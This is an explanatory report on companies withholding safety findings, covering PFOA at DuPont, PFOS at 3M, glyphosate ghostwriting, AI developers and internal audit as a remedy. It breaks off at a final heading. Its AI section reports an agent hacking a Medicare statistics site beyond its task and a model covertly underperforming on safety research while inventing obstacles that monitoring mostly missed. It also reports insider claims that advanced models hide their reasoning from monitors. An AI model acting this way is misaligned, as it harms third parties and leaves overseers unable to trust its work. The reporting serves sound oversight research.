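PFOA and PFOS are PFAS, a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals that repel water and grease and hardly break down in nature. Starting in 1951, DuPont bought PFOA from 3M and used it to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. DuPont staff called the chemical C8.

In *The Devil they Knew* (2023), Gaber, Bero and Woodruff examined 39 internal documents from the two companies. In 1961 DuPont's chief of toxicology reported that chemicals used with Teflon enlarged rats' livers even at low doses, and advised staff to handle them "with extreme care". By 1970 DuPont's laboratory had found C8 highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when swallowed. In 1979 two dogs died two days after a single dose of 450 milligrams.

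In 1978 DuPont's physician found raised liver enzymes nearly four times as often in employees who worked near Teflon as in a comparison group. The company had two laboratories repeat the tests. Both found the same trend, but they used different ranges for a normal reading. A doctor might defend either range, but DuPont chose the more permissive one after seeing the results. Under that range most of the worrying results became normal, and the company concluded that it had no conclusive evidence of a health problem.

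In March 1981, 3M told DuPont that researchers had seen eye damage in the pups of rats given PFOA. DuPont looked at eight pregnancies among its own workers, and two of the babies had eye defects. A third was healthy but had 0.055 ppm of PFOA in its umbilical cord blood, compared with 0.078 ppm in its mother's blood. EPA later estimated the average blood level in the general population at about 0.005 ppm.

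DuPont moved women away from the chemical and presented this as a precaution. In answers it prepared for employees that April, the company said it knew of "no evidence of birth defects caused by C-8 at DuPont". Two cases among eight births cannot establish a cause, and later studies did not reproduce the eye damage in rats. But the workers never learned of the two cases, so they could not ask their own doctors about them.

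DuPont did not tell EPA about the 1981 measurements either. In 1982 it sent the agency data showing that PFOA crossed the placenta in rats, but did not mention that it had measured the same thing in a person. In 1997, under the plant's waste permit, EPA asked for all "known toxicological information" on PFOA, and DuPont again left out the 1981 measurements.

Meanwhile the chemical was getting into drinking water. DuPont found it in the local public supply in 1984, and later bought the wells of the nearby town of Lubeck. The town drilled new ones 2.7 miles from the plant. On June 6, 1991, DuPont set its own safety guideline for drinking water at 1 part per billion (ppb), a level it expected to have no effect on people exposed around the clock. Seventeen days later, DuPont measured 2.4 ppb in one of the new wells. Tap water in homes reached 3.9 ppb that summer.

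DuPont decided that it did not have to report that PFOA was in people's tap water at several times the company's own guideline. One of its reasons was that EPA already knew, because the company's 1990 waste report had mentioned PFOA in the town's wells. EPA replied that the passage gave the impression of an old leak, confined to wells that DuPont was buying. The passage did not indicate that PFOA was in people's tap water at such levels.

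EPA's enforcement chief, Nakayama (2005), in *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order*, set out when the agency finally received each finding:

| Finding | DuPont had it | EPA received it | Sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFOA in umbilical cord blood | 1981 | March 2001 | Opposing lawyer |
| Home tap water above 1 ppb | 1988 | March 2001 | Opposing lawyer |
| Three rat studies of related chemicals | 1997 | Winter 2004–05 | DuPont, after EPA had filed charges |
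| Raised PFOA in the blood of 12 neighbours | 2004 | September 2004 | Opposing lawyer |

In September 2000, a lawsuit forced DuPont to give the 1981 document to Robert Bilott, a lawyer representing people who lived near the plant. DuPont still did not send a copy to EPA. Bilott sent one six months later.

In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on research and school science projects. EPA (2005) called it the largest civil administrative penalty the agency had ever obtained. ENR reported that DuPont settled "without any admission of liability".

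The maximum penalty was far higher. Nakayama calculated that the cord blood finding alone had gone unreported for 7,204 days, which at up to $27,500 a day came to $183.8 million. But DuPont was ready to argue that the human data only confirmed what the rat data had already shown, and if a judge agreed that the omission had not directly disrupted EPA's work, the maximum fell to $6.1 million. A five-year limit on old violations might have reduced the penalty further or barred it. EPA also risked getting nothing over the drinking water, partly because a 1990s programme that reduced penalties for late reports had left the rules unclear.

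According to Gaber and colleagues, the whole settlement was less than 2% of the $1 billion DuPont earned from PFOA each year. Nakayama nevertheless expected it to deter other companies, and noted that companies had sent EPA significantly more reports since the agency filed its first complaint. Private lawsuits cost much more. An independent science panel, funded under a settlement with residents, linked PFOA to kidney cancer, testicular cancer and other illnesses. The resulting injury claims came to $670.7 million.

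The drinking water rules suggest what officials could have done with better information. In 2002 DuPont had to provide alternative water only to households whose water contained more than 150 ppb of PFOA, according to EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements*. DuPont's 3.9 ppb was well below that threshold but above the company's own guideline, which had been 1 ppb for eleven years. EPA lowered the threshold to 0.5 ppb in 2006 and to 0.07 ppb in 2017 as the evidence grew.

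Gaber and colleagues conclude that the industry knew PFAS were toxic 40 years before the public health community did. That overstates the gap for the animal evidence, since their own literature search found published studies from the 1980s that reported liver damage, but it fits the human evidence better. The documents they used came from Bilott's litigation, so this evidence has the same bias as the drug companies' court records.

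### PFOS at 3M

3M used related chemicals in Scotchgard, a stain repellent, and in food packaging, and the body breaks them down into PFOS. ProPublica's *How 3M executives convinced a scientist the forever chemicals she found* (2024) reports that in the late 1970s company scientists fed PFOS to rats every day. A daily dose of about 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight killed half of the rats, and 4.5 milligrams per kilogram could kill a monkey within weeks. People were taking in far less, but PFOS builds up in the body.

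In 1979, 3M executives consulted Harold Hodge, a respected toxicologist, but told him only part of what they knew. Hodge urged them to find out whether the chemicals were in people's blood. If the levels were high and widespread and the chemicals stayed in the body for a long time, he warned, "we could have a serious problem". The official notes of the meeting left this out.

Two academic scientists found a fluorine compound in human blood and asked 3M whether Scotchgard might be the source. Richard Newmark, a 3M chemist, identified the compound as PFOS. He later told a colleague that company lawyers had urged his laboratory not to admit that it was PFOS.

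That colleague was Kris Hansen, a 28-year-old chemist who knew nothing of this history. In 1997 her boss, Jim Johnson, asked her to check an outside laboratory's finding of PFOS in American Red Cross blood, which should have been clean. Hansen tested blood from hundreds of people and found PFOS in every sample. Her managers suggested that her equipment was contaminated. She cleaned the whole laboratory, but the results stayed the same. She then found blood samples without PFOS, from rural China and from before 3M began making the chemical, which ruled out an error in her method.

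In early 1999, Hansen presented her work to 3M's chief executive and other senior managers. By her account, they asked who had told her to do the research and whom she had told about it, and the chief executive appeared to fall asleep. Afterwards her new boss, Dale Bacon, told her to run only the experiments a supervisor requested, share the data only with that person, and not ask what the results meant. Another scientist took over the PFOS research.

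Some of this rests on memories more than 20 years old. Bacon told ProPublica he did not remember specifics, Newmark did not remember Hansen at all, and 3M left most of the reporter's questions unanswered. But Hansen's typed notes of her talk with Newmark survive among company records that Minnesota's attorney general released. Johnson's account also closely matches hers. He said he had found PFOS in the blood of the general public in the 1970s, and that he gave Hansen the job knowing what she would find. Some of his earlier work had come directly from company lawyers, and he refused to discuss that work.

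In a May 1998 letter, 3M reported part of Hansen's work to EPA. It said that it had found PFOS in blood samples from around the country and that the chemical had caused "no adverse effects" at the levels measured in its workers, but it did not mention the animal studies from the 1970s. Hansen did not know about the letter or the animal studies. She could prove that nearly everyone had been exposed, and other people at 3M knew that the chemical was toxic. Because the company kept these findings separate, Hansen, the person most likely to raise an alarm, believed for years that PFOS was safe.

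Even a partial report led EPA to ask questions, and in May 2000, under pressure from the agency, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS. That spring EPA had also asked 3M for any unpublished studies of its fluorochemicals that the agency had not seen. According to EPA's *Consent Agreement and Final Order*, 3M handed over more than 600 studies and then another 700 by the end of the year.

3M searched this material and other files for studies that it may have been required to report under section 8(e). EPA treated the failure to report 234 of them as violations, with penalties agreed beforehand of $15,000 for each of the five studies with human data and $6,000 for each of the rest. Including penalties for some other reporting failures, the total in 2006 was about $1.5 million. According to EPA's *3M Company Settlement* (2006), the company disclosed the violations voluntarily and neither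 admitted nor denied breaking the law. In 2024 EPA declared that PFOS was likely to cause cancer and that no level of it was safe.

### Why the reporting duty failed

EPA could not demand a study it had never heard of. Under section 8(e), the company had to recognise that a result was serious, decide that the law covered it and send it in. The people making those decisions worked for the business that stood to lose from a report, and nobody outside could check a decision not to report. 3M divided the work in a way that made it hard for a scientist like Hansen even to recognise that a result was serious.

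DuPont could also use the exception for information that EPA already had to defend withholding findings. The company could cite rat studies or a sentence in a waste report, and EPA could not call these inadequate until it had seen the better evidence. Fines did little to discourage withholding because they came only after someone else had exposed the omission or the company had come forward, and by then the oldest violations were the hardest to punish.

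The duty also covers only information that a company "obtains". One that never tests its chemical has nothing to report.

### Glyphosate

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup. In 2000, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, three scientists from outside the company, concluded in a review in the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. The review became one of the most cited articles on glyphosate.

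In 2017 a lawsuit brought by people with non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer, made public an internal Monsanto email, which California Insider dates to February 2015. In it, an employee proposed saving money on a new paper by having Monsanto do the writing, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that the company had handled a review in 2000 this way.

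The journal retracted the review in late 2025, eight years after the email became public. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports that two researchers, Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, had asked for the retraction that July. Martin van den Berg, one of the journal's chief editors, said that nobody had complained to him before. His notice cites the apparent role of Monsanto employees as unnamed co-writers and the authors' reliance on unpublished Monsanto studies for their conclusions on cancer, although other studies existed. The notice adds that the authors may have received undisclosed payments from Monsanto, and that it is unclear which parts the company's employees wrote, according to Nestle (2026).

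Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, replied that the article had properly acknowledged the company's involvement. The article thanked Monsanto scientists for "significant contributions" to the exposure assessments and named employees who gave "scientific support". These acknowledgments disclosed that Monsanto was involved, but readers would not gather from them that the company might have drafted the text. The evidence for ghostwriting is also limited, because the email is one employee's brief recollection 15 years later. New York Medical College, where Williams worked, investigated and found "no evidence" that he had broken its rule against putting his name to a ghostwritten paper. In July 2026, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues argued in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* that the journal should reverse its decision.

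The retraction does not settle whether glyphosate causes cancer, since a ghostwritten review can still be correct. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classified glyphosate as "probably" carcinogenic to humans in 2015. Bayer says that regulators worldwide have independently assessed the evidence and found that it is not. EPA, which was preparing a new assessment when the journal acted, told The New Lede that it would not rely on the retracted article (*Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study*, 2025). The dispute over authorship matters because readers gave the review extra weight as the work of outsiders.

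### No approval step to force disclosure

A drug company must submit its trials to a regulator to get permission to sell its product. Merck still presented its death counts in a misleading way, but the FDA had enough of the numbers to ask about them within months. Regulators also review pesticides such as glyphosate and can examine the studies themselves.

Vinyl chloride, PFOA and PFOS never had to pass such a test. The 1976 act requires manufacturers to notify EPA at least 90 days before they start making a new chemical, but these three had already been in production for decades. When EPA asked DuPont in 1997 what it knew about PFOA, the agency had no way to tell that DuPont's answer left out the measurements from 1981.

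## What is documented about suppressed findings at AI companies

Suppressed findings are much less well documented at AI companies than at drug and chemical companies. Meta's leaked research is an exception, but most of it concerns social networks. For the other developers, the evidence consists of a few documents written at the time, a few people who spoke under their own names, a larger number who spoke anonymously, and counts of the companies' publications. The documents are the strongest evidence, as they were in the drug cases. A named witness has a reputation to lose, and others can question the account. An anonymous source may know just as much, but readers cannot judge the person's motives. Publication counts are the weakest evidence of suppression because they include only published work.

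### The Medicare breach

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have, and had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent hacked the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information.

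OpenAI told a government agency on September 10 that its agent had hacked the agency's website 84 days earlier. For much of that time, OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach. It found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs after a July incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. But its security team had recorded the breach internally by August 12, so OpenAI knew for at least 29 days before telling the agency.

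The warning then went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, first looked at it about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on September 15. Because of delays within the government, the prime minister's office didn't learn of the breach until nine days after the email arrived.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). According to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the company had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, and it acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Bayer's employees gave a similar reason for not telling the FDA about the Trasylol results. In both cases, the agencies could have used even incomplete findings. Services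 Australia began checking and fixing the flaw only in mid-September, and until then someone else might have exploited it.

The delay counts as suppression, but the released messages do not show that OpenAI meant to hide the breach. The company also reported the breach without a lawsuit or a leak, which DuPont never did with its measurements of PFOA in cord blood.

### Timnit Gebru's paper at Google

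An older dispute, in 2020, was over the veto of a paper that Timnit Gebru, who co-led a Google AI ethics team, wrote with colleagues inside and outside the company. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued that large language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudices from their training text, and produce fluent writing that can mislead people. Google was already using such models in its search engine.

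Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. She asked who had objected and why, and wrote that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says that she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, gave the company's account in an email to staff. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper one day before a deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. He also said it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. These are ordinary criticisms that the conference's own reviewers could have considered, and they would better justify asking for changes than removing the authors' names.

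Google and Timnit Gebru agree that Google objected to the publication of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", but disagree about why. The paper still appeared in March 2021, since two co-authors worked at the University of Washington and did not need Google's permission. It mostly reviewed published research, so Google was not hiding data that only it had. In Dong's thyroid study, by contrast, the drug company's contract covered the only data.

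Drawing on internal communications and interviews, Reuters reported in *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) that Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics" and had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light. Such requests can alter a paper's wording even when the company allows publication.

### OpenAI's economists

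Safety research can include studies of economic harm, such as job losses. In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing such work. According to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025), WIRED relied on four sources, some of whom said the company preferred to publicise favourable results, such as an estimate that its products save users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

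The report centred on Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left OpenAI that September and now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reports that his internal farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team had left. The complaint carries some weight because it is attributed to a named researcher, but the public knows his message only through WIRED's unnamed sources, and the published extracts do not identify a paper that OpenAI blocked.

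WIRED did see one document, a Slack message that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, sent to staff after Cunningham left. Kwon wrote that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that because OpenAI also puts AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes." He may have meant that OpenAI should work on solutions as well as describe problems, or that researchers should withhold a problem until the company has a solution to offer. His message is much more ambiguous than SmithKline Beecham's memo on Study 329, which advised publishing the positive data.

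OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and that the team's "rigorous analysis" covered disruption as well as benefits. A larger team can still hold back some results, so his reply does not fully answer the complaint. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, who previously worked in political damage control.

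Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, made a related complaint under his own name. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that the company's work was "reviewed from so many different angles" that he found it hard to publish on every topic he cared about. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding his team, which worked on readiness for very advanced AI, and moving its economic researchers elsewhere in the company. Brundage had experienced the review process himself, so he was well placed to judge how restrictive it was. But he described a general burden and did not name a finding that went unpublished.

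### The studies that OpenAI reportedly dropped

A more specific allegation followed in April 2026. Sun (2026), in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, an essay first published in the New York Times, reported that Lehane and his team "appeared to deprioritize" research that could produce unflattering results. Multiple unnamed sources listed the subjects:

- the environmental effects of AI
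- differences in ChatGPT use between men and women, and between cities and the countryside
- how ChatGPT influences people's career decisions
- long-run economic forecasts

An employee who had worked with Lehane told Sun that whenever someone wrote a paper about a negative aspect of AI, Lehane would refuse to release it "until we have a solution". If that is accurate, some of the papers already existed, so the complaint is about more than a change in priorities. Such a rule would also delay the worst findings longest, because the hardest problems take longest to solve.

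Lehane described his approach differently, saying he wanted OpenAI's economists to inform public policy rather than do "niche" academic research: "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." Data on how ChatGPT affects career choices does not seem too theoretical to help policymakers, though forecasting the economy decades ahead may be a poor use of a research team's time.

Sun says in *notes on AI, labor, and China* that she spent two and a half months on the essay and interviewed more than 50 people. Her wording was cautious, but others soon made it stronger. In *AI Politics 13*, Saunders wrote that Lehane had "killed or sidelined" the projects, and inferred that OpenAI had produced long-run forecasts and chosen not to publish them, which Sun did not report. She does not say how far any of the listed studies had got, so nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI suppressed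 results, stopped work halfway or turned down proposals.

OpenAI has published research on some of the same subjects. *How people are using ChatGPT* reported that the gap in usage between men and women was shrinking, and the OpenAI Signals website offers downloadable data on where people use ChatGPT. The company also runs a research exchange that brings in outside economists. These projects show that OpenAI did not ban work on these subjects. But a shrinking gap is good news for the company, so publishing it doesn't show whether OpenAI would have published a bad result. A dated list of the studies that staff proposed, with the reason each one stopped, would settle much of the dispute.

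### What publication counts can show

Strauss and colleagues avoided the problem of unnamed sources by counting papers. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The team searched an open database for phrases such as "language model", then added papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites that the database lacked. They used a language model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them by subject.

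The researchers split the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. By this measure, the companies produced 1,527 papers on generative AI and the universities produced 3,578. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', so the companies were not neglecting safety as a whole.

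The researchers then searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-stakes uses and risks. The matches made up 4% of all the companies' generative AI papers, not just of those on safety, and 6% of the universities'. Some of the differences by subject were larger:

| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
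| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 6 | 16 |
| Factual and coding errors | 24 | 28 |

No paper in the sample covered the risk that people become addicted to chatbots or form relationships with them. Companies wrote about factual and coding errors at roughly twice the rate universities did. These errors are embarrassing, but customers want them fixed, so companies have a commercial reason to study them. The pattern fits the theory that business interests shape which subjects companies study, but it does not show that anyone hid a result.

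Counts of published studies cannot show how many studies a company held back, because they leave out how many it started. Suppose one company begins six studies of persuasion and publishes them all, while another begins 60 and publishes six. Both have a count of six, although the second has held back 54. Drug researchers could find changed outcomes by comparing published trials with their protocols, but outsiders have no comparable record of the studies that AI companies start.

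The count also misses some bad news that companies did publish. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, the reports that accompany new models, even though these acknowledge risks such as persuasion. They also did not collect papers by hand from Meta's website, and a keyword search can miss relevant papers that use other words.

The number of public papers seems to have dropped between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, but this fall is just as hard to interpret. Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that the company may be deliberately publishing less to protect its competitive position. They also point to its change from a research laboratory into the maker of Gemini, Google's main AI product. Staff who move to product work may write fewer papers.

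### Bad news that the companies published

Companies have also released findings that made them look bad. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model covertly did worse work on some safety research. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The company then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research on improving AI's abilities. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other. An earlier model had shown essentially no gap.

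OpenAI also disclosed that its monitoring had mostly missed the behaviour and that the company had not found the exact cause. Customers and regulators could reasonably hold both facts against OpenAI, so a company determined to hide evidence about its models' safety would have had good reason to withhold this report.

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had also published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June, so readers often learned of them months later. OpenAI chose which cases to describe and when, and *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) observes that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The 19 cases could therefore be nearly all of OpenAI's incidents of this kind or a small selection.

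Some published findings concern harm to users. The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes how OpenAI's safety researchers worked with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people who agreed to use it daily. Platformer reported that the research linked heavy use with loneliness and less socialising. This was not good publicity for OpenAI, though the link does not prove that ChatGPT made anyone lonely, since lonely people may turn to chatbots more often. Outside partners can make a result harder to suppress if their contract lets them publish.

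Anthropic has also published unwelcome results about AI coding agents, which are among its most popular products. Sun describes an experiment in which junior engineers who relied on these agents did not finish tasks much faster and understood their work less well afterwards. Saunders argues that publishing bad results has become part of Anthropic's brand. That may be true, but evidence that AI slows learning gives customers a reason to buy less of it, whereas a warning that AI is dangerously powerful can also serve as advertising.

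These examples show that AI companies do not suppress every damaging result, but they cannot establish how often suppression happens, for the same reason that publication counts cannot.

### Staff who disagree with management

Some reports of alarm inside AI companies describe a problem other than suppressed findings. In November 2026, Mills reported, based on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the most powerful unreleased models. Some people wanted to stop training new ones. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and others feared executives would put profit first.

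Both sides in this dispute know about the risks but disagree about what to do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have discussed the risks publicly. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security. Employees may be right that these steps are too weak, but an executive who hears a warning and rejects it has not suppressed it.

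The sources also described something closer to an unpublished finding. They said that some of the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or write misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. The public would benefit from seeing the evidence, but none of the sources quoted accuses a company of blocking a paper about it. This matters for the design of safeguards, because a right to publish would help a researcher whose paper the company had blocked but not an employee who had shown executives the evidence and failed to persuade them.

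### Comparison with the drug and chemical cases

In the Merck and DuPont cases, dated evidence proves that the company had a specific result, and people who needed it went without it for years. No AI case described here has all three elements. The Medicare breach has the result and the dates, but OpenAI's known delay lasted about a month and the company ended it. Google tried and failed to stop a paper that contained little secret information. The allegations about OpenAI's economists suggest a longer effort to avoid bad news, but no result that the company withheld has become public.

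AI companies have delayed a warning, tried to block a paper and, according to several insiders, discouraged unwelcome research, but the record does not yet show an AI developer hiding proof of serious harm for years. Employees may be reluctant to supply such proof. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three people whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 say the company punished them for speaking up about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information.

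The lack of a closer match is weak evidence that none exists, because the documents in the older cases took years to emerge. SmithKline Beecham's memo on Study 329 became public after a little over five years, Merck's analysis of deaths after about seven, and DuPont's cord blood measurement reached the EPA after 20. OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022. If an AI company had written an analysis like Merck's in 2025 and it took as long to emerge, it would become public around 2032.

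## Deciding who safety researchers report to and who can stop a study

In several of these cases, the people who decided what happened to a finding were also responsible for the product or the company's image. A company can have safety researchers report to someone else, but separating them from product teams makes their research harder to do and to act on, because those teams hold the data, know how the system works and decide what to change.

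### Appointments, money and the power to stop

If a product executive can dismiss the head of safety research, the head risks losing the job by reporting bad news about the product. One remedy is to require a board vote for any such dismissal. This helps only if the directors' own positions are secure. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) recounts that OpenAI directors who reportedly felt that Sam Altman had withheld important information dismissed him in 2023, then had to resign after protests from staff and the public. The chief executive should also have some say in the appointment, because executives who distrust the head of safety research may leave that person out of meetings until a new model is nearly finished.

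A study can end for lack of money or computing power even if nobody orders it stopped. In the invented chatbot case, cutting the test from 10,000 questions to 1,000 would probably hide the dangerous advice. Researchers who must ask a product team for computing time before each study will also tend to propose studies that the team likes. The board can prevent this by setting the unit's budget and computing share a year ahead and letting the unit's head divide them up. A fixed share may run short when a worrying model appears, so the unit also needs a way to ask for more. It should still use the product teams' logs and testing tools, since building its own would be expensive.

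Studies sometimes need to be stopped, for example because the method is not working, the company is about to drop the feature under study, or the experiment is dangerous. Product staff are often the first to know, so they should be able to request that a study end. If they could end it themselves, they could also stop a study because it threatens a launch. The decision is safer with the head of safety research, who would record the date and the reason. Executives need an emergency power to halt a dangerous experiment, but the halt can lapse after a couple of weeks unless the board extends it.

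Even after a study is finished, its findings can be softened before they reach the board. Schuett points out that outside directors work part-time and depend on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. The board should therefore get serious findings in the researchers' own words. The product team should get the same text on the same day so it can spot mistakes, start on a fix, and send the board a separate reply. Directors can't read everything, so the company needs to agree in advance which findings are serious enough to send.

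Pay can undo these protections. Schuett notes that people who evaluate models they helped to build already have strong incentives to play down worrying results. A bonus for launching on time adds another. One argument for tying some pay to the product is that researchers with no stake in it may ask for endless tests, but the company can address that by rewarding accurate work delivered on schedule. Shares are harder to deal with because AI companies use them to attract staff, and a finding that delays a model may lower their value. At the least, the company can fix share awards in advance so that no manager can reduce them after an unwelcome result.

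Money can affect a researcher's independence even after they leave a company. When Miles Brundage left OpenAI, the company offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models for his own research. Meyer (2024) reports in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Brundage had not decided whether to accept, because the offers "may compromise the reality and/or perception of independence."

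### Three models from medicine

Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules for the laboratory and animal studies behind applications to sell drugs and chemicals, requires each testing facility to have a quality assurance unit. FDA's *Organization & Personnel* compares the American and international versions and shows that they all separate the people who check a study from those who run it. The separation applies to each study, so an employee can check one study and work on another.

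The EPA's version is in *Quality assurance unit*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR). The unit keeps a master schedule of every study at the facility, with its start date, status and director. It inspects each study at intervals and immediately tells the study director and management about any problem likely to affect the study's integrity. At the end, it compares the final report with the raw data and signs a statement listing the dates it inspected the study and reported the results to management. A manager who later claimed not to have known about a problem would have to explain that statement.

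An AI company could use such a unit to catch altered results. The unit would be less useful against suppression, because it reports to management and has no duty to tell outsiders what a study found. It checks whether staff followed the study plan, but a plan can leave out the most important question. The master schedule would show that a study stopped halfway, but it would not list one that a manager rejected before it began.

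A data monitoring committee oversees a clinical trial while it is running. Its members, usually doctors and statisticians from outside the company, can see how each treatment group is doing. The company and the treating doctors normally can't, which makes it harder for them to adjust the trial to suit the results. The committee can recommend stopping the trial if patients seem to be coming to harm. Merck's longer Vioxx trial, protocol 078, had no such committee.

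An AI company could set up a similar committee for a gradual release, with the power to recommend a halt if reports of harm passed an agreed level. It could not copy the secrecy, though, because a product team needs to see reports of harm every day to fix faults.

The European Union requires a company licensed to sell a medicine there to have a qualified person for pharmacovigilance, who is responsible for the company's system for monitoring drug safety. This person lives and works in the EU, and regulators have their name and contact details. The company must give them enough authority to influence how the system works.

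Naming one person makes it harder for a warning to get lost between departments, as Bayer said had happened with its Trasylol study. But the company chooses and pays the qualified person, and one employee may be easier to pressure than a committee.

### The monitoring committee for VIGOR

VIGOR was a large Merck trial that compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen. Its monitoring committee was formally separate from the company, but its chair, the rheumatologist Michael Weinblatt, had financial ties to Merck. According to *Timeline* (2007), a chronology of the Vioxx affair, Weinblatt declared on February 7, 2000 that he and his wife owned $72,975 of Merck stock. Eight days later he agreed to join a Merck advisory board on Vioxx. The contract, which he signed in March, paid $5,000 a day for 12 days of work over two years. The committee had held its last formal meeting by then, but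 some patients in the trial were still taking the drugs.

The trial also had a cut-off date for heart problems, and the first analysis left out any that doctors reported later. When Merck submitted its paper to the *New England Journal of Medicine* that May, the data included only 17 of the 20 heart attacks among patients on Vioxx. By one account, the date came from a plan that Merck proposed and Weinblatt accepted. But Schnitzer, a researcher who had run trials of all the major drugs of this type, told Pharm Exec that the committee set the date. Schnitzer was then leading trials for a company that had recently made a deal with Merck.

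Weinblatt denied having a conflict of interest, saying that the committee had completed its task. None of this proves that the shares or the contract influenced a decision. But Weinblatt had declared the shares and remained chair, so disclosure did not remove the doubt. A stricter rule would bar committee members from owning the company's shares or doing other paid work for it until at least a year after the trial ends.

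### Internal audit at AI companies

Many large companies have an internal audit team, which checks how well the company manages its risks and reports directly to the board. Schuett argues that developers of the most advanced AI need one too, and found no sign that any of them had set one up.

In the arrangement Schuett describes, product teams manage risks day to day, and specialists support and challenge them. Internal audit checks the work of both. If the chief risk officer tells the board that a new model is safe enough, the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that judgement. Auditors could ask why the company tested for some dangers and not others, and sit in on meetings where staff discuss the results. They could also check whether the company keeps its promises to pause work when its safeguards are too weak.

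This partly eases the conflict between independence and closeness, because safety researchers can work near the product teams if someone else, who reports to the board, checks whether anyone is interfering with them. But Schuett acknowledges that executives often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people know both auditing and AI. Audits can also delay releases. Schuett cites studies from other industries that link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but part of that link may exist because well-run companies hire good auditors.

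Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that auditors can examine the model itself, the systems around it (such as monitoring and access controls), or the way the company makes decisions. Checks on a model show its dangers most directly but quickly go out of date. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an annual check would cover roughly one in three. Decision-making changes more slowly, costs less to audit, and is where an auditor would be most likely to find a blocked warning.

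Outside auditors look more independent, but letting them see sensitive information increases the risk of a leak. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a compromise, in which a head of audit on the company's staff brings in outside specialists. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves this choice to the companies that sign it, but they must make someone responsible for checking how they manage the most serious risks and for reporting the results to the board or a similar body.

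### Anthropic's review of its own risk reports

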